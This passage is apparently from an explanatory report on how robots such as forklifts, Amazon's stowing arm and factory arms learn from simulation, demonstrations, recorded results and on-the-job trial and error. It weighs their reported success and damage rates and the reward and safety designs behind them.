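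The model forklift had to take a pallet off a truck, back out, look to its right for a zone of the colour named in the written instruction, and set the pallet down there. A conventional program with access to exact positions drove 1,179 runs in simulation, of which 898 succeeded. They came to 9.38 hours of data. People then steered the physical model forklift through 58 runs, which took 0.8 hours. The vision-language-action model trained on the simulated runs, then on the real ones.

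During training it also had to name the stage the job had reached, such as picking up or backing out. The stage it named did not directly control the forklift. The exercise was meant to keep the network attentive to the features of the pictures that matter for the instruction. Oishi and Ito trained one version without it, and two more with a single source of data:

| Version | Successes in 18 | Rate |
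|---|---|---|
| Simulated and real runs | 18 | 100% |
| Simulated and real runs, without naming the stage | 7 | 39% |
| Real runs only | 9 | 50% |
| Simulated runs only | 0 | 0% |

A run counted as a success if the load stayed on the pallet and the centre of the pallet ended up in the right zone. If the first and third versions were equally good, a gap as large as 18 to 9 would appear in only about one in a thousand experiments. The simulated runs very probably helped, although the version with both sources was also trained for three times as many steps.

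The version that did not name the stage mostly failed by taking the pallet to the wrong place. It was trained on the same simulated runs as the best version but did no better than the one trained only on real runs. The nine extra hours of simulated driving apparently helped little unless the network also learned to keep track of the job. The gap between 39% and 50% is only two trials, so it doesn't show that the simulated runs hurt performance.

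### Why simulation alone scored zero

Oishi and Ito think the simulated data had too little variety because a single control program had done all the driving, even though they had varied the lighting, colours, load and camera positions. A policy that copies recorded driving is vulnerable to this because, as Chen and colleagues explain, a small deviation can put it in a situation missing from its recordings, where it makes a larger error, and the errors build up. People steering by hand wander off course and correct themselves, so even 58 of their runs would contain some examples of recovery.

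The explanation is plausible, but Oishi and Ito did not test it. They could have done so by adding random disturbances to the control program and training the model again. Until someone runs that test, differences between the real and simulated pictures could also be the cause.

The zero and the first experiment's 60% do not show that trial and error transfers from simulation to reality better than copying does, because the experiments differed in almost everything else. There is a reason to expect that it would, since a policy that learns by trial and error makes its own mistakes and practises recovering from them. But the first task was a short approach from varied starting points, while the second was a sequence of stages that took people about 50 seconds and always began some 15 centimetres from the pallet. The networks and the tests of success differed too. For the same reasons, 100%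 against 60% does not show that the newer method is better. A fair comparison would give both methods the same task in the same simulator.

### How much 18 successes prove

If a forklift fails with probability $p$ in each independent trial, it gets through $n$ trials without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a perfect record leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

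$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 18 trials, $p$ is about 15%. A forklift that drops or misplaces one pallet in seven would have roughly a one-in-sixteen chance of succeeding in all 18 trials. If it moved 1,000 pallets a day, it would fail about 150 times a day.

To show a failure rate below one in 1,000, the forklift would need about 3,000 consecutive trials without a failure. At 50 seconds each, the trials would take about 42 hours, plus time for resets. A person can pick up the model with one hand, so the trials would endanger nobody. They would take a few weeks of dull work and would be a sensible next step.

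The formula also applies only if the trials are a fair sample of the work. Oishi and Ito tested in the same two rooms where people had recorded the demonstrations, with three colours and three arrangements of the load. They state that the results do not establish robustness to other surroundings, pallet positions or layouts. Drivers often lift a pallet from deep inside a truck, set it down near the edge and insert the forks again more deeply. The forklift never had to do this, or to nudge apart pallets that were in each other's way. In a busy loading bay, the true failure rate could be well above 15%.

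### Fourteen times as long and 2,744 times as heavy

A machine 14 times as long, wide and high as another has $14^3 = 2{,}744$ times the volume and, if made of the same materials, 2,744 times the mass. At 1/14 scale, the 4,000-kilogram truck from the earlier examples would weigh about 1.5 kilograms and its 1,000-kilogram load 364 grams.

The harm a dropped load can do grows faster than its mass, because a full-size load also falls 14 times as far. At 6 metres, the full-size load stores about 59,000 joules. The model's load, at the equivalent height of 43 centimetres, stores 1.5 joules, about as much as an apple held at head height. Pallet boards also become weaker relative to their load. Their cross-section grows by a factor of 196 while the weight on them grows by 2,744, so each square centimetre bears 14 times as much, and a clumsy fork entry that leaves a model pallet intact could split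 a real one.

Braking also changes with scale. A smooth pallet of any size starts to slide at a deceleration of about 2 metres per second squared. The model forklift can brake at that rate from 7 centimetres a second, where the speed penalty began, and stop within 1.2 millimetres, so the policy could practically ignore momentum. A full-size truck at the corresponding speed of about 1 metre a second needs 24 centimetres, which is 14 times as far in proportion to its length.

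Delays also matter more. The vision-language-action model took about a tenth of a second to calculate its commands, so the system ran it five times a second and carried out commands based on pictures between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds old. A truck moving at 1 metre a second travels 20 to 40 centimetres during that delay. This is tolerable for planned movements, but it would be far too long for reacting to a person who steps into the aisle, so the protective stop could not depend on the model.

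The model forklift's job is harder in one respect, because objects fall and tip over more quickly at a small scale, leaving it less time to react. A load toppling from 43 centimetres lands in 0.3 seconds, compared with 1.1 seconds from 6 metres. However, a full-size truck's heavy hydraulics may use up much of the extra time.

Testing on a small model is still a good idea because it is cheap and can reveal a policy that misreads reflections or confuses two colours. It reveals little about momentum or broken boards, so a full-size simulator would have to cover those before the first full-size trial.

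### Simulators in which nothing breaks

Practice in simulation is safe, but it can teach a robot harmful habits because most robot simulators calculate forces and movements without recording whether anything would have broken. If pushing a fragile item aside is the quickest way to put a box on a shelf, the policy gets the full reward for doing so and learns to repeat it.

Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OOPSIEVERSE*, added damage to two simulators of household tasks. Each object starts with a health of 100 and loses some whenever the load on it exceeds what it can bear:

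$$d = \Lambda \max(\varepsilon - E,\; 0)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the load, calculated from the contact forces, $E$ is the load the object can take unharmed, and $\Lambda$ is how quickly it breaks beyond that. The program multiplies the damage by a weight and subtracts the result from the task reward. When a policy learned from scratch to put down a plate, the share of attempts that succeeded without damage rose from almost 0% to over 80%.

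The method also reveals damage caused by policies that look successful. Nvidia's vision-language-action model GR00T opened a simulated microwave door in 92% of attempts, but did so without harming anything in only 4%. On a real robot arm, Balaji and colleagues compared two policies that had learned by copying, one of them only from recordings with little damage. Over 20 trials each, both finished the task about equally often. The policy trained on the low-damage recordings knocked over fragile objects or spilled water on a laptop in 15% of trials, compared with 75% for the other.

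Toyota's first reward already included a simple guard of this kind, the penalty for moving the pallet. But that penalty was the same at each step whether the forks nudged the pallet or rammed it, and a fork that split a board without shifting the pallet would have drawn no penalty. A damage score would account for both kinds of damage, but someone has to enter how much load each object can bear, and the formula only approximates how things break. A warehouse would need values for shrink-wrapped bottles, ceramic tiles and rack posts. The posts matter most, and the simulator would also have to model the collapse of a rack.

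### Three learned policies under a fixed planner

Chen and colleagues simulated a whole forklift job, from leaving the dock to placing a bale of cotton on its target spot. They divided the work among three policies. One drove using a laser scanner, one picked up the bale using a camera, and one placed it using the measured distance from the target. A fixed set of rules determined which policy controlled the forklift and sent it back to try again after a failed pick-up.

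The policies first copied 10,000 runs by a conventional program and then improved by trial and error. Chen and colleagues compared several versions over 500 simulated trials each:

| Version | Success | Collisions | Placement error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional program | 84.2% | 5.8% | 4.1 cm |
| Copying only | 76.5% | 10.2% | 3.9 cm |
| Trial and error only | 88.1% | 1.5% | 1.8 cm |
| Copying, then trial and error | 94.2% | 2.1% | 1.5 cm |
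| The same, without the fixed planner | 68.5% | 28.4% | 1.5 cm |

Toyota's results are some of the best evidence for trial and error in forklifts. Policies trained only to copy a teacher performed worse than the teacher did. After practice, the same policies outperformed the teacher, collided about a fifth as often as before and placed the bale more than twice as accurately. They also learned to make small corrections near the target that nobody had programmed.

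The last row supports restricting what learning controls. Without the planner, the same kind of policy collided in more than a quarter of trials, because a forklift that failed to pick up its bale still went on to the next stage. An ordinary rule prevented most of those collisions.

All these figures come from a simulator. The settings list only one random seed, so repeating the training might give different results. Even if the 2.1% collision rate held, it would mean about 21 collisions in 1,000 jobs. Chen and colleagues warn that sensor delays and uneven floor grip may make a real forklift behave differently from the simulated one. They plan to move the policies to a real forklift next.

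### A full-size forklift that did not learn to drive

*ADAPT* gives the most detailed results for a full-size forklift, and that forklift's driving involves no trial and error. The machine weighs about 1,700 kilograms and can lift 1,500. Conventional software plans its routes and controls its forks, while a neural network finds the pallets.

That network trained on more than 150,000 pairs of artificial images. To narrow the gap between simulation and reality, the team removed colours, whereas Toyota varied them. The network receives only a map of distances, calculated the same way from real and artificial stereo images, so paint and printed labels largely disappear from its input. Because the network only locates pallets, its training needed no exploration and could not damage anything.

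ADAPT moved 84 pallets in 303 minutes of operation on an outdoor test site and needed a person's help 25 times. Most of these interruptions were collision warnings that somebody had to clear by checking the path and pressing a button. Manual control took up 13 minutes, 10 of them because of one fault in satellite positioning. A driver with more than 20 years' experience did the same jobs in 83% of the time ADAPT took.

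Fixed rules also handle the riskiest moment. If the forks are out of line about 20 centimetres from the pallet, the controller abandons the approach and starts again, which takes up to 30 seconds. *ICP-Based Pallet Tracking for Unloading on Inclined Surfaces by Autonomous Forklifts* (2026) also used a conventional controller on a real forklift. The forklift set down empty and loaded pallets on surfaces tilted by 2 to 4 degrees, and withdrew its forks without dragging the pallet in all four test conditions.

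These results weaken the claim that forklifts need trial and error to handle varied pallet positions. However, engineers have been adjusting ADAPT since 2019, and the tests used only one standard type of pallet. The comparison with the driver also slightly supports learning on the job. After his first set of runs, he found a better place to turn, which made him significantly faster. ADAPT's planner does not improve with experience, so an engineer would have to make a change like that.

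### Learned control on a five-tonne loader

No one seems to have published a test of a full-size forklift that learned to drive by trial and error. In March 2026, KION, a German forklift manufacturer, presented an autonomous truck as a step from simulation-based development to real operation (KION, 2026). But engineers also use simulators to test conventional software, so this description alone doesn't show that the truck's control was learned.

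Learned control has worked on other heavy machines at full size. *Task Space Control of Hydraulic Construction Machines using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) moved a policy from simulation to a full-size Brokk 170, a remote-controlled demolition machine. In *Heavy Metal Acrobatics*, Lorentz, Egli and colleagues (2026) taught a five-tonne skid-steer loader, a compact digger-like vehicle with a bucket in front, to rock itself up onto its two front wheels, balance there and drive around.

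The team's first problem was the hydraulics, which respond late and unevenly to commands. They drove the real machine back and forth for an hour and a half and trained a network to predict its wheel speed from the previous 1.8 seconds of commands and speeds. With this network in the simulator, all the trial and error could run on one desktop computer. The team varied the machine's balance in each trial, pushed it at random and added errors to its sensor readings. Controllers trained without the sensor errors were unreliable on the real loader.

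Well into its training, the simulated loader still landed so hard on its rear wheels that the front ones bounced. It then learned to soften the landing by driving backwards just before contact. A real loader would have been unlikely to survive enough landings to learn this.

For the real tests, the team fitted a bar to keep the loader from tipping over backwards and small wheels to protect the bucket. They left both out of the simulation so that the policy could not learn to rely on them. The loader got up and balanced in 34 of 37 attempts. All three failures happened with the arm at 34 degrees, outside the range of 29 to 31 degrees used in training. The raised arm made the machine harder to slow down, and the bucket hit the ground. At 28 degrees, also outside the training range, the loader succeeded in all 11 attempts.

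The loader is good evidence that a policy trained in simulation can work on a full-size machine, even in a manoeuvre where a mistake could wreck it. It also reduces some of the doubt that the Toyota model leaves about momentum and hydraulics. But the loader balanced with an empty bucket, and a forklift's load changes from job to job. Raising the loader's arm by three degrees was enough to cause failures, because the policy had no measurement of the arm and had not been trained with it that high. A forklift's policy would need to receive the height and weight of its load and be trained across the whole range that the truck can lift. In the first real trials, a fixed limit could keep the load within the range already tested.

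## Amazon's shelf-stowing robot and learning from recorded results

A robot can also learn from the records of its own work. Amazon has a robot that puts items into crowded fabric shelves using a handful of movements designed by engineers. A model trained on the results of earlier attempts can predict which movement will succeed, so the robot learns to choose among these movements but doesn't invent new ones. Hudson, Hooks and colleagues (2025) report in *Stow* that the robot had made over 500,000 stows in a large working warehouse. Amazon presented it in May 2025 as Vulcan, a name that also refers to a second robot that takes items off the shelves.

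Wheeled robots carry the shelves to workstations. Semi-transparent elastic bands across the front of each bin stop items from falling out on the way but also hide part of the contents. One warehouse can hold more than a million different items, and new ones keep arriving, so engineers cannot program a separate movement for each one. People stow items by hand more than 14 billion times a year.

### Engineered movements and learned predictions

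A person checks each item before the robot gets it and holds back liquids and already damaged goods. The robot then chooses from a store of up to 32 items. It grips an item between two paddles with built-in conveyor belts, while a second machine hooks the elastic bands out of the way. A thin aluminium plank slides out of the gripper and pushes the bin's contents aside, and the belts feed the item into the gap. Because the plank does the pushing, the new item seldom scrapes against the items already in the bin.

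Engineers programmed five movements. Two place the item in free space, either upright or lying flat. The other three first sweep the bin's contents to one side, and differ in how the plank gets between the bin wall and the nearest item. The robot uses force sensors to limit how hard it pushes and to measure how much room a sweep has created.

Neural networks turn camera images into a map of each bin as it would look without the bands. The team trained them on artificial images and hand-labelled photographs, and their distance estimates are off by about 1.2 centimetres on average. Fixed formulas then use the map to estimate how much room a sweep could create, with a typical error of 4 centimetres. A network trained on force records from past sweeps made this estimate with a typical error of 2.5 centimetres, but the team tested it only on recorded data.

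The remaining learned part predicts whether a movement will succeed and how long it will take. It consists of decision trees, which sort attempts by features such as how much taller the bin is than the item. This part is the most relevant to trial and error because its predictions change what the robot does next.

### How the robot matches an item to a bin

With 32 items in store and up to 52 bins within reach, there can be 1,664 pairs of item and bin, and the robot might use any of several movements for each. The program first discards combinations that break fixed rules, such as the one against putting heavy items high up. For each remaining combination, it estimates the stowing rate the robot would have after the attempt:

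$$\mathbb{E}[\text{rate}] = p\,\frac{N+1}{T+t_1} + (1-p)\,\frac{N}{T+t_0}$$

Here $N$ is the number of items stowed so far, $T$ is the time it took to stow them, and $p$ is the predicted probability of success. The attempt takes $t_1$ if it succeeds and $t_0$ if it fails.

Suppose the robot has stowed 10 items in 160 seconds, a rate of 225 an hour. An insertion into free space has a 91% chance of success and takes 10.9 seconds, or 18.2 if it fails, so it would raise the expected rate to 229 an hour. A sweep with a 67% chance of success that takes 13.7 seconds, or 19.7 if it fails, would lower the expected rate to 219, so the program chooses the insertion. Sweeps can still be worthwhile once the free space has run out, because swapping shelves takes about six seconds, during which the robot stows nothing.

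The formula treats a torn book the same as an item returned safely to the store, since neither adds to $N$. In the team's records, failed insertions into free space took an average of 10.2 seconds when they caused a defect and 18.2 seconds when they were harmless. A match likely to end in a drop could therefore score slightly better than one likely to end in a harmless return. A penalty for defects would correct this.

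### Why most wrong predictions cost only time

A wrong prediction sends the arm to a bin where the item does not fit, but it cannot make the arm move in an untested way. After a sweep, the robot compares the room it has made with the item's width. If there is too little room, it returns the item to the store without trying to insert it. If the item hits something on the way in, the belts can stall or the gripper can stay too far open, and the robot then pulls the item back.

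These checks use force and position measurements and do not depend on the predicted probability. They serve roughly the same purpose as the recovery controller on Google's walking robot, but they have an advantage because the bin stays still while the program computes a response, whereas a falling robot keeps moving.

However, these checks may not detect that a thin or soft item has missed the bin, because such items transmit little force. In one case, a soft toy in a plastic bag caught on the edge of a bin, bent downwards and fell to the floor, and the sensors gave no clear sign of trouble.

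### The results of 100,000 attempts

Human observers labelled the outcomes of 100,000 consecutive attempts. In an unproductive attempt, the robot failed to stow the item but kept hold of it and harmed nothing.

| Outcome | All attempts | Into free space | After a sweep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful | 85,859 | 72,390 | 13,469 |
| Unproductive | 9,311 | 4,530 | 4,780 |
| Defective | 4,830 | 2,875 | 1,955 |

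The defects consisted of 3,767 cases in which something fell to the floor, 244 in which the robot damaged an item, and 819 other problems, such as items sticking out of a bin. Sweeps caused a defect in 9.7% of attempts, compared with 3.6% for insertions into free space.

About 14% of attempts failed, and 1.7% of those failures damaged something. These figures are close to the 20% and 1% assumed in the invented forklift example. Two thirds of the robot's failures were harmless, which is strong evidence that engineers can limit the harm from failures in a real warehouse. But in these attempts the robot matched items to bins with a simpler rule, which ranks movements by their past success rates. The figures therefore reflect how well the hardware, the checks and the learned vision work, not the learned predictions of success.

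Many unproductive attempts failed because the plank could not get in beside a long, rigid item, or because the sweep made less room than expected. In one case, a package hidden behind the lip of the bin jammed the others together.

Hudson and colleagues attribute more than a quarter of the damage to items hitting the floor. In another 14% of cases, a book's pages caught on a neighbouring item during insertion and folded back. The gripper crushed lightweight boxes in 10% of cases because it always squeezed with the same force, and the plank damaged items in 6%. A weaker grip would be an easy fix for the crushed boxes. Damage to books is harder to prevent because even a small overlap can bend the pages. Better predictions could help the robot avoid placing books in tight gaps, but if books need a gentler movement, engineers have to design it.

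The engineers had the robot continue when the bands did not open properly, which happened in 4.8% of stows, because 60% of these attempts still succeeded and trying took only one to four extra seconds. These attempts caused 19% of the drops. By these figures, about 15% of them ended in a drop, compared with 3% of other stows. Abandoning them all would have prevented roughly 700 drops but also lost about 2,900 successful stows. The team is developing a model for deciding when the robot should stop, and says the present rule has to change before the system grows.

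### People, robots and 34 million damaged items

In March 2025, people stowed an average of 243 items an hour, and the robots working on the same floor averaged 224. People are slower when they have to crouch or climb a step ladder. The team estimates that human stowers would be 4.5% faster if robots filled the top rows, and nobody would need the ladder.

The paper gives no damage rate for people, so the robot's 0.24% could be better or worse than theirs. If the robot did all 14 billion stows a year, it would damage about 34 million items, and items would fall to the floor more than 500 million times. The robot is meant to handle only 80% of items, so a fairer estimate of the damage is 27 million items a year. One robot working at 224 stows an hour would damage something about every hour and a half.

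Hudson and colleagues write that such a system is commercially viable only if damage is very rare, and that expanding it will require much more work on defects. At the same rate, a forklift would damage two or three of every 1,000 pallets it moved, some of them several metres above the floor.

### Exploring in one attempt out of twenty

Most of the training data came from the simple ranking rule, which always puts the largest item into the smallest space that leaves a set margin. The records therefore contain many attempts near that margin and very few elsewhere. A model trained only on these records would have to extrapolate to predict the outcome of a tighter fit.

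To fill this gap, the team let the robot explore with real stock. In up to 5% of attempts, the program relaxed its margins or picked at random from the movements that looked possible on the map. This was much gentler than the random motor commands that wore out gearboxes at Delft, because each random choice started a complete movement with its force limits and checks in place.

The team did not report the outcomes of the exploratory attempts separately. If those attempts made up 5% of 100,000 attempts and were three times as likely to cause damage as the average, they would have added about 24 damaged items. A warehouse might well accept that damage in exchange for a lasting improvement.

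In a separate test at one workstation, the team assigned arriving shelves at random to the ranking rule or the learned predictions. The robot stowed 308 items an hour with the rule and 326 with the predictions, a modest gain of 6% that was unlikely to be due to chance. The test covered 922 shelves and measured only speed, so it does not show whether learning also reduced drops and damage. The predictions also need new data whenever engineers change a movement.

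A much larger comparison involved Robin, an Amazon arm that picks packages off a conveyor with suction cups. Huxiu's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026) reports that engineers first wrote rules based on package size and height, then trained a model on records of picks made at work to predict which grasp would hold. Over about 1.16 million picks with each method, the failure rate was 7.7% with the best conventional rule and 6.3% with the model. This sample is large enough to show that learning from recorded results can improve a working robot's success rate.

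### Amazon's robots since 2025

By June 2025, the trial of Vulcan in Spokane, Washington, had grown from six robots to 30 (Leonida, 2025, *Amazon's Vulcan Robot is Set to Revolutionize Order Fulfillment*). In October 2026, Huxiu reported that Amazon had more than a million robots, but most only moved things around. It had thousands of arms that handle individual items or packages. Amazon expected to more than double its fleet of arms during 2026 and to use Vulcan more widely in 2027.

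Amazon does not expand its use of every robot it develops. It announced Blue Jay, a system of several coordinated arms, in October 2025, but had stopped using it by February 2026, according to a note later added to *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon’s latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025). Amazon does not seem to have published newer damage figures for the stowing robot.

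The sister robot, which picks items out of the bins, protects the goods by refusing risky attempts, but people then have to do those picks. In early results from January to March 2025, it received 6,561 requests, tried to extract an item in 5,157 of them and succeeded in 4,690. It therefore succeeded in 91% of its attempts but only 71% of requests. In about 19% of requests, the robot could not deal with the bands or find a safe enough way to pick the item, so the software passed the job to a person. A wheeled robot then had to carry the whole shelf to another station, which can add to congestion.

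### A motor line that learned from 20 minutes of demonstrations

Two factory trials published in 2026 used demonstrations instead of records of a robot's own choices. In the more successful one, two robot arms inserted and soldered three cables into each electric motor at a plant in Pohang, South Korea. Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), all from the robot maker Neuromeka, report in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* that a fixed program controlled the sequence. They used learning only where parts varied, such as when guiding a flexible cable into a hole with less than a millimetre to spare.

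The team needed about 8 minutes of recorded data for picking up the motors, under 20 for inserting the cables and 4 for bringing the soldering iron into place. Most of it came from people steering the robot. For the cables and the soldering, the team then let the trained policy run until it failed and recorded a person correcting the failure. These corrections totaled 54 seconds, but they covered mistakes the policy actually made.

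The system ran for 5 hours and 10 minutes and produced 108 motors. Of 324 cable operations, 322 succeeded. In both failures, a cable caught on the edge of a hole, then snapped in and vibrated. It was fully inserted for a moment, so the network that detects success ended the task before the cable settled halfway out. Both failures involved a black cable, and each motor has only one black cable, so two of the 108 motors needed repair. Each repair took a person about 47 seconds. The team later added a rule that the cable must appear fully inserted for half a second, which takes less work than more training.

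Kim and colleagues had also tried reinforcement learning on the real machine. It repeatedly damaged the tips of the cables and the soldering iron, needed a lot of human help and often settled on a poor solution. They do not report how many parts broke, but their experience is direct evidence from a factory that the damage and human effort involved in exploration can outweigh its benefits when people can demonstrate the task in minutes.

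The arms worked without a fence. A neural network detected people from laser measurements and slowed or stopped the robot. These interruptions made production 9% slower, whereas a conventional distance rule would have made it 23% slower. The network has no safety certification, and it determines when the way is clear, which is the hardest role to justify for a learned detector. This is more tolerable because the arms move with little energy. The team calculated that a collision at the reduced speed would involve at most 0.3 joules, which is below the limits it used for hands, arms and torso, but not the limit for the face. The loaded forklift in the earlier example has over 30,000 times as much energy.

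### A packaging trial that fell short after ten hours

At a Siemens factory in Erlangen, Germany, a two-armed robot had to pick a transparent bag from a pile and tuck it into a cardboard box beside the product. The bag held a manual and a cable, and the box would not close if anything stuck up. Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task*, trained a vision-language-action model called Pi0.5 on 2,535 demonstrations, about ten hours of data, but its success rates "did not meet expectations".

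The researchers give no overall success rate. In one of the two hardest trials, each with about 30 bags, one type of mistake occurred in 7.7% of the failures, which fits one of 13 failures or two of 26. If there were 13 failures, the robot succeeded a little more than half the time.

In 65% of failed attempts, some of the contents stayed on top of the product. In 23%, the robot picked up several bags at once because it could not tell transparent bags apart. Poor grasps and incomplete insertions each occurred in 15%. A large share of the failures occurred because the cameras had a poor view of the bag, so more demonstrations recorded through the same cameras would probably not have helped much.

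The amount of data does not explain why one trial worked and the other did not. Kim and colleagues fixed the motor in a holder, cropped the pictures to the area around the hole and used a force sensor to detect a stuck cable, so their policies had little left to learn. When they trained Pi0.5 on the same small set of recordings, it was less reliable than their specialised controllers. The Siemens robot had the harder job of handling see-through bags in a loose pile, and its model received no force measurements that could have made up for the poor view.

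### What recordings leave out

A policy can copy only what a person manages to do through the robot. People packing such bags by hand shake them so that the contents sink to the bottom. The Siemens operators could not do this consistently with the robot's arms, and the model had no memory to keep track of a repeated movement. The team replaced shaking with a slow lift, during which gravity helps settle the contents. A robot that learned by trial and error might have found a better way to settle them, and advocates of that method argue that this is why copying limits how well a robot can perform.

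Recordings of recoveries can also be misleading. Zhu and colleagues collected 242, but the operators steered the robot into the failures themselves, and the researchers acknowledge that the robot's own failures may look different. They recommend letting the policy run until it gets into trouble, then having a person take over, which is close to what the motor team did. This lets the robot make mistakes without choosing actions at random, but the person has to step in before anything breaks.

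Records of a robot's own work contain its real mistakes, but few serious ones. The 100,000 stows included more than 14,000 failures from which a model could learn to predict success, but only 244 cases of damage, spread over books, boxes and everything else. Suppose a new kind of package tears in one sweep out of 1,000. After 500 sweeps there is a 61% chance that none has torn, in which case the records would make the sweep look harmless.

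A forklift could learn in a comparable way, with a model choosing between a few tested ways of entering a pallet and learning from which ones succeeded. With its load low and people kept away, the forklift could try the ways the model was less sure would work, and back out when a sensor on the forks detected resistance. This would probably produce enough failed entries within weeks for the model to learn from, but no useful record of injuries, so engineers would still have to set the distance the forklift keeps from people.

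## Robots that learn by trial and error at work

Some robot makers go further than Amazon and use trial and error on real machines to change the movements themselves. They argue that robots cannot become reliable enough for industry without it. Humanoid's *KinetIQ Ascend*, published in June 2026, makes this argument and describes an experiment to support it. The company's two-armed robots practised three jobs for three to five days each. Afterwards, they did all three faster and failed far less often at two of them.

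### The argument for practising on the real machine

A policy that copies demonstrations works at the speed of the people who steered the robot and repeats their mistakes. Humanoid found that playing the movements back faster helps only up to a point, because the arm starts to pull away before the gripper has time to close. Copying also doesn't teach a robot what to avoid, so if a person pressed too hard in a recording, the policy learns to press too hard.

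A policy copied from a person can also learn the wrong reason for an action, because the person may remember something the robot can't or see the scene from another angle. For example, a forklift driver may slow down in one aisle because he remembers a cracked floor plate. If a cleaning machine stands there in every recording, the policy may learn to slow down for the machine instead. The robot would then hit the plate at full speed once somebody moved the machine. A robot that practised in the aisle would be jolted by the plate, and if the jolt lowered its reward, it would learn to slow down for the plate.

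Humanoid relies heavily on simulators to develop its methods, and its simulated robots routinely reach 100% success. But the company struggles to simulate grippers, objects and the contact between them accurately for many different workplaces. Practice on the real robot avoids the differences between simulation and reality. These differences matter less for some machines. The five-tonne loader, for example, learned its balancing task entirely in simulation.

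Another argument for letting robots learn at work is that some problems only appear there. In *Learning while Deploying* (2026), the robot maker AgiBot gives the example of a kitchen robot that trained well in a laboratory but must then work at a customer's slightly higher counter with a transparent cocktail shaker. AgiBot wants robots to learn from everything that happens at work, including failed attempts, partial progress and moments when a person takes over.

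The argument for learning at work is much stronger when a fleet of robots can share its experience. If a problem occurs once in 10,000 jobs, a forklift that does 200 jobs a day encounters it about every 50 days. A fleet of 500 forklifts encounters it about ten times a day. Humanoid plans to use its customers' robots in this way, and to count each time a supervisor rescues a robot as a failure that the policy should learn to avoid.

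### Compliant arms and a stop that backs out

Humanoid's robots start with a vision-language-action model that has copied demonstrations. They then practise for a simple reward:

$$R = r_{\text{success}} + \alpha\, r_{\text{error}}$$

Here $r_{\text{success}}$ is the reward for completing the task, $r_{\text{error}}$ is a penalty for mistakes the robot can recover from, such as a missed grasp, and $\alpha$ is the weight of that penalty. There is no separate reward for speed, because discounting already favours quick successes.

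The program explores by adding random noise while the model generates a movement. The engineers set the noise as high as they could without noticeably degrading the policy, so the robot tries variations on a competent movement. Such small variations seldom lead to much faster movements, so the engineers also raised the playback speed in steps. In one run, a 25% increase cut the average reward from about 0.8 to 0.4 before practice restored it, and the next increase caused a similar dip. If the reward roughly matched the success rate, failures tripled for a while, and a customer whose robots learned this way would have to tolerate such periods.

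Humanoid acknowledges that "the robot must try new actions, some of which are damaging", and that preventing breakage is a major part of the work. The first protection is a compliant arm, which gives way when it meets unexpected resistance. This works only until a joint reaches the end of its range, when the force passes into the robot's structure and can overload it. Stiffer control would keep the joints away from their limits, but the arm would absorb less of each impact.

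The engineers therefore added a stop that works independently of the compliant control. The robot measures the force and torque at its wrist and halts as soon as they cross a set threshold. It then quickly retracts the arm by replaying its recent commands in reverse, a response Humanoid compares to a pain reflex.

A stop also ends the trial, so the robot loses the reward it could still have earned. Leaving out the penalty for small mistakes, the expected reward is

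$$(1-q)\,p\,\gamma^{T}$$

where $q$ is the chance of triggering the stop, $p$ the chance of success if the stop does not trigger, and $T$ the time the task takes. Suppose a fast grasp takes 10 seconds and triggers the stop 10% of the time, a careful one takes 15 seconds and triggers it 1% of the time, and both otherwise succeed. With $\gamma = 0.99$ per second, the fast grasp is worth 0.81 and the careful one 0.85, so the robot learns to be careful. Humanoid reports that the stop triggered less and less often over a run. A policy that only copies cannot learn this, because nothing in its training makes a stop costly.

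The incentive has two weaknesses, however. With $\gamma = 0.98$, the reward slightly favours the fast grasp, so a setting that engineers choose for speed also affects how often the robot hits things. The reward also penalises a stop no more than any other failure. If a gentle pull frees a jammed item 5% of the time, and a hard pull frees it half the time but otherwise triggers the stop, the reward favours the hard pull. A separate penalty for each stop would correct this, and it could grow with the measured force.

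### What several days of practice achieved

| Task | Practice | Success before | Success after | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving steel bearing rings from a bin to a conveyor | 5 days | 60% of grasps | 67% of grasps | 291 to 412 rings an hour |
| Picking a bottle from a tote and handing it to a person | 3 days | 80% | 98% | up 85% |
| Lifting a tote off a table with both arms | 4 days | 77.6% | 98.9% | 122 to 279 totes an hour |

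Humanoid measured these gains against the original policy, which it kept frozen and ran in about one trial in ten throughout training. Real conditions change over time, so a comparison with the first day can mislead. In one run the average reward rose from about 0.6 to 0.75, but the frozen policy improved just as much, so the rise was not evidence that training had helped. Any company that lets its forklifts learn should make the same comparison.

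The bearing-ring robot practised only the picking, which is the hard part, but it did the whole job faster afterwards. The handover robot practised only with water bottles, but its output also rose by 40% with snack cans and by 13% with small soft bags. Some of the skill therefore carried over, though less to the bags, which called for a different grasp.

Practice also changed behaviour that the reward did not cover. In long runs, the idle arm and the torso slowly drifted out of position. Eventually the movements began to oscillate and training broke down. The problem came from how the program joins one short sequence of movements to the next, and the engineers fixed it by adding a term to the training objective. A forklift rewarded only for entering pallets might similarly drift in how high it carries its forks, which is a good reason to set that height outside the learned policy.

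If forklifts could improve as much as the tote-lifting robot did, there would be a strong case for letting them practise. At the invented site with 1,000 insertions a day, where 1% of failures do damage, a forklift that fails as often as the unpractised robot would do damage about twice a day. One that fails as rarely as the practised robot would do damage about once every nine days. Even if training caused 20 damaging events, as in the example of 10,000 insertions, the reduction in damage would make up for them within ten days. But this assumes the site would otherwise use the unpractised policy, when it could also train the forklift in a simulator or leave the job to a driver.

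Humanoid's target is a 99.9% success rate. At 98.9%, a robot lifting totes at full speed still fails about three times an hour. The company expects more practice alone to close the gap, because its real robots have so far improved along the same curve as simulated ones that went on to reach 100%. This is an extrapolation, and the last failures may have causes that the simulator leaves out. A 99.9% success rate could at least be tested quickly, because the roughly 3,000 lifts needed without a failure would take less than 11 hours at 12.8 seconds each.

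### Practice that made robots better, and sometimes worse

The best evidence that copying limits a robot comes from a larger fleet. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, Chao Yu, Shu'ang Yu and colleagues (2026) trained AgiBot's two-armed robots on five tasks, including folding T-shirts and assembling a stool. People steering the robots succeeded in about 81% of trials. Policies that copied their demonstrations and corrections also averaged 81%, and practice then raised the average to 97.3%.

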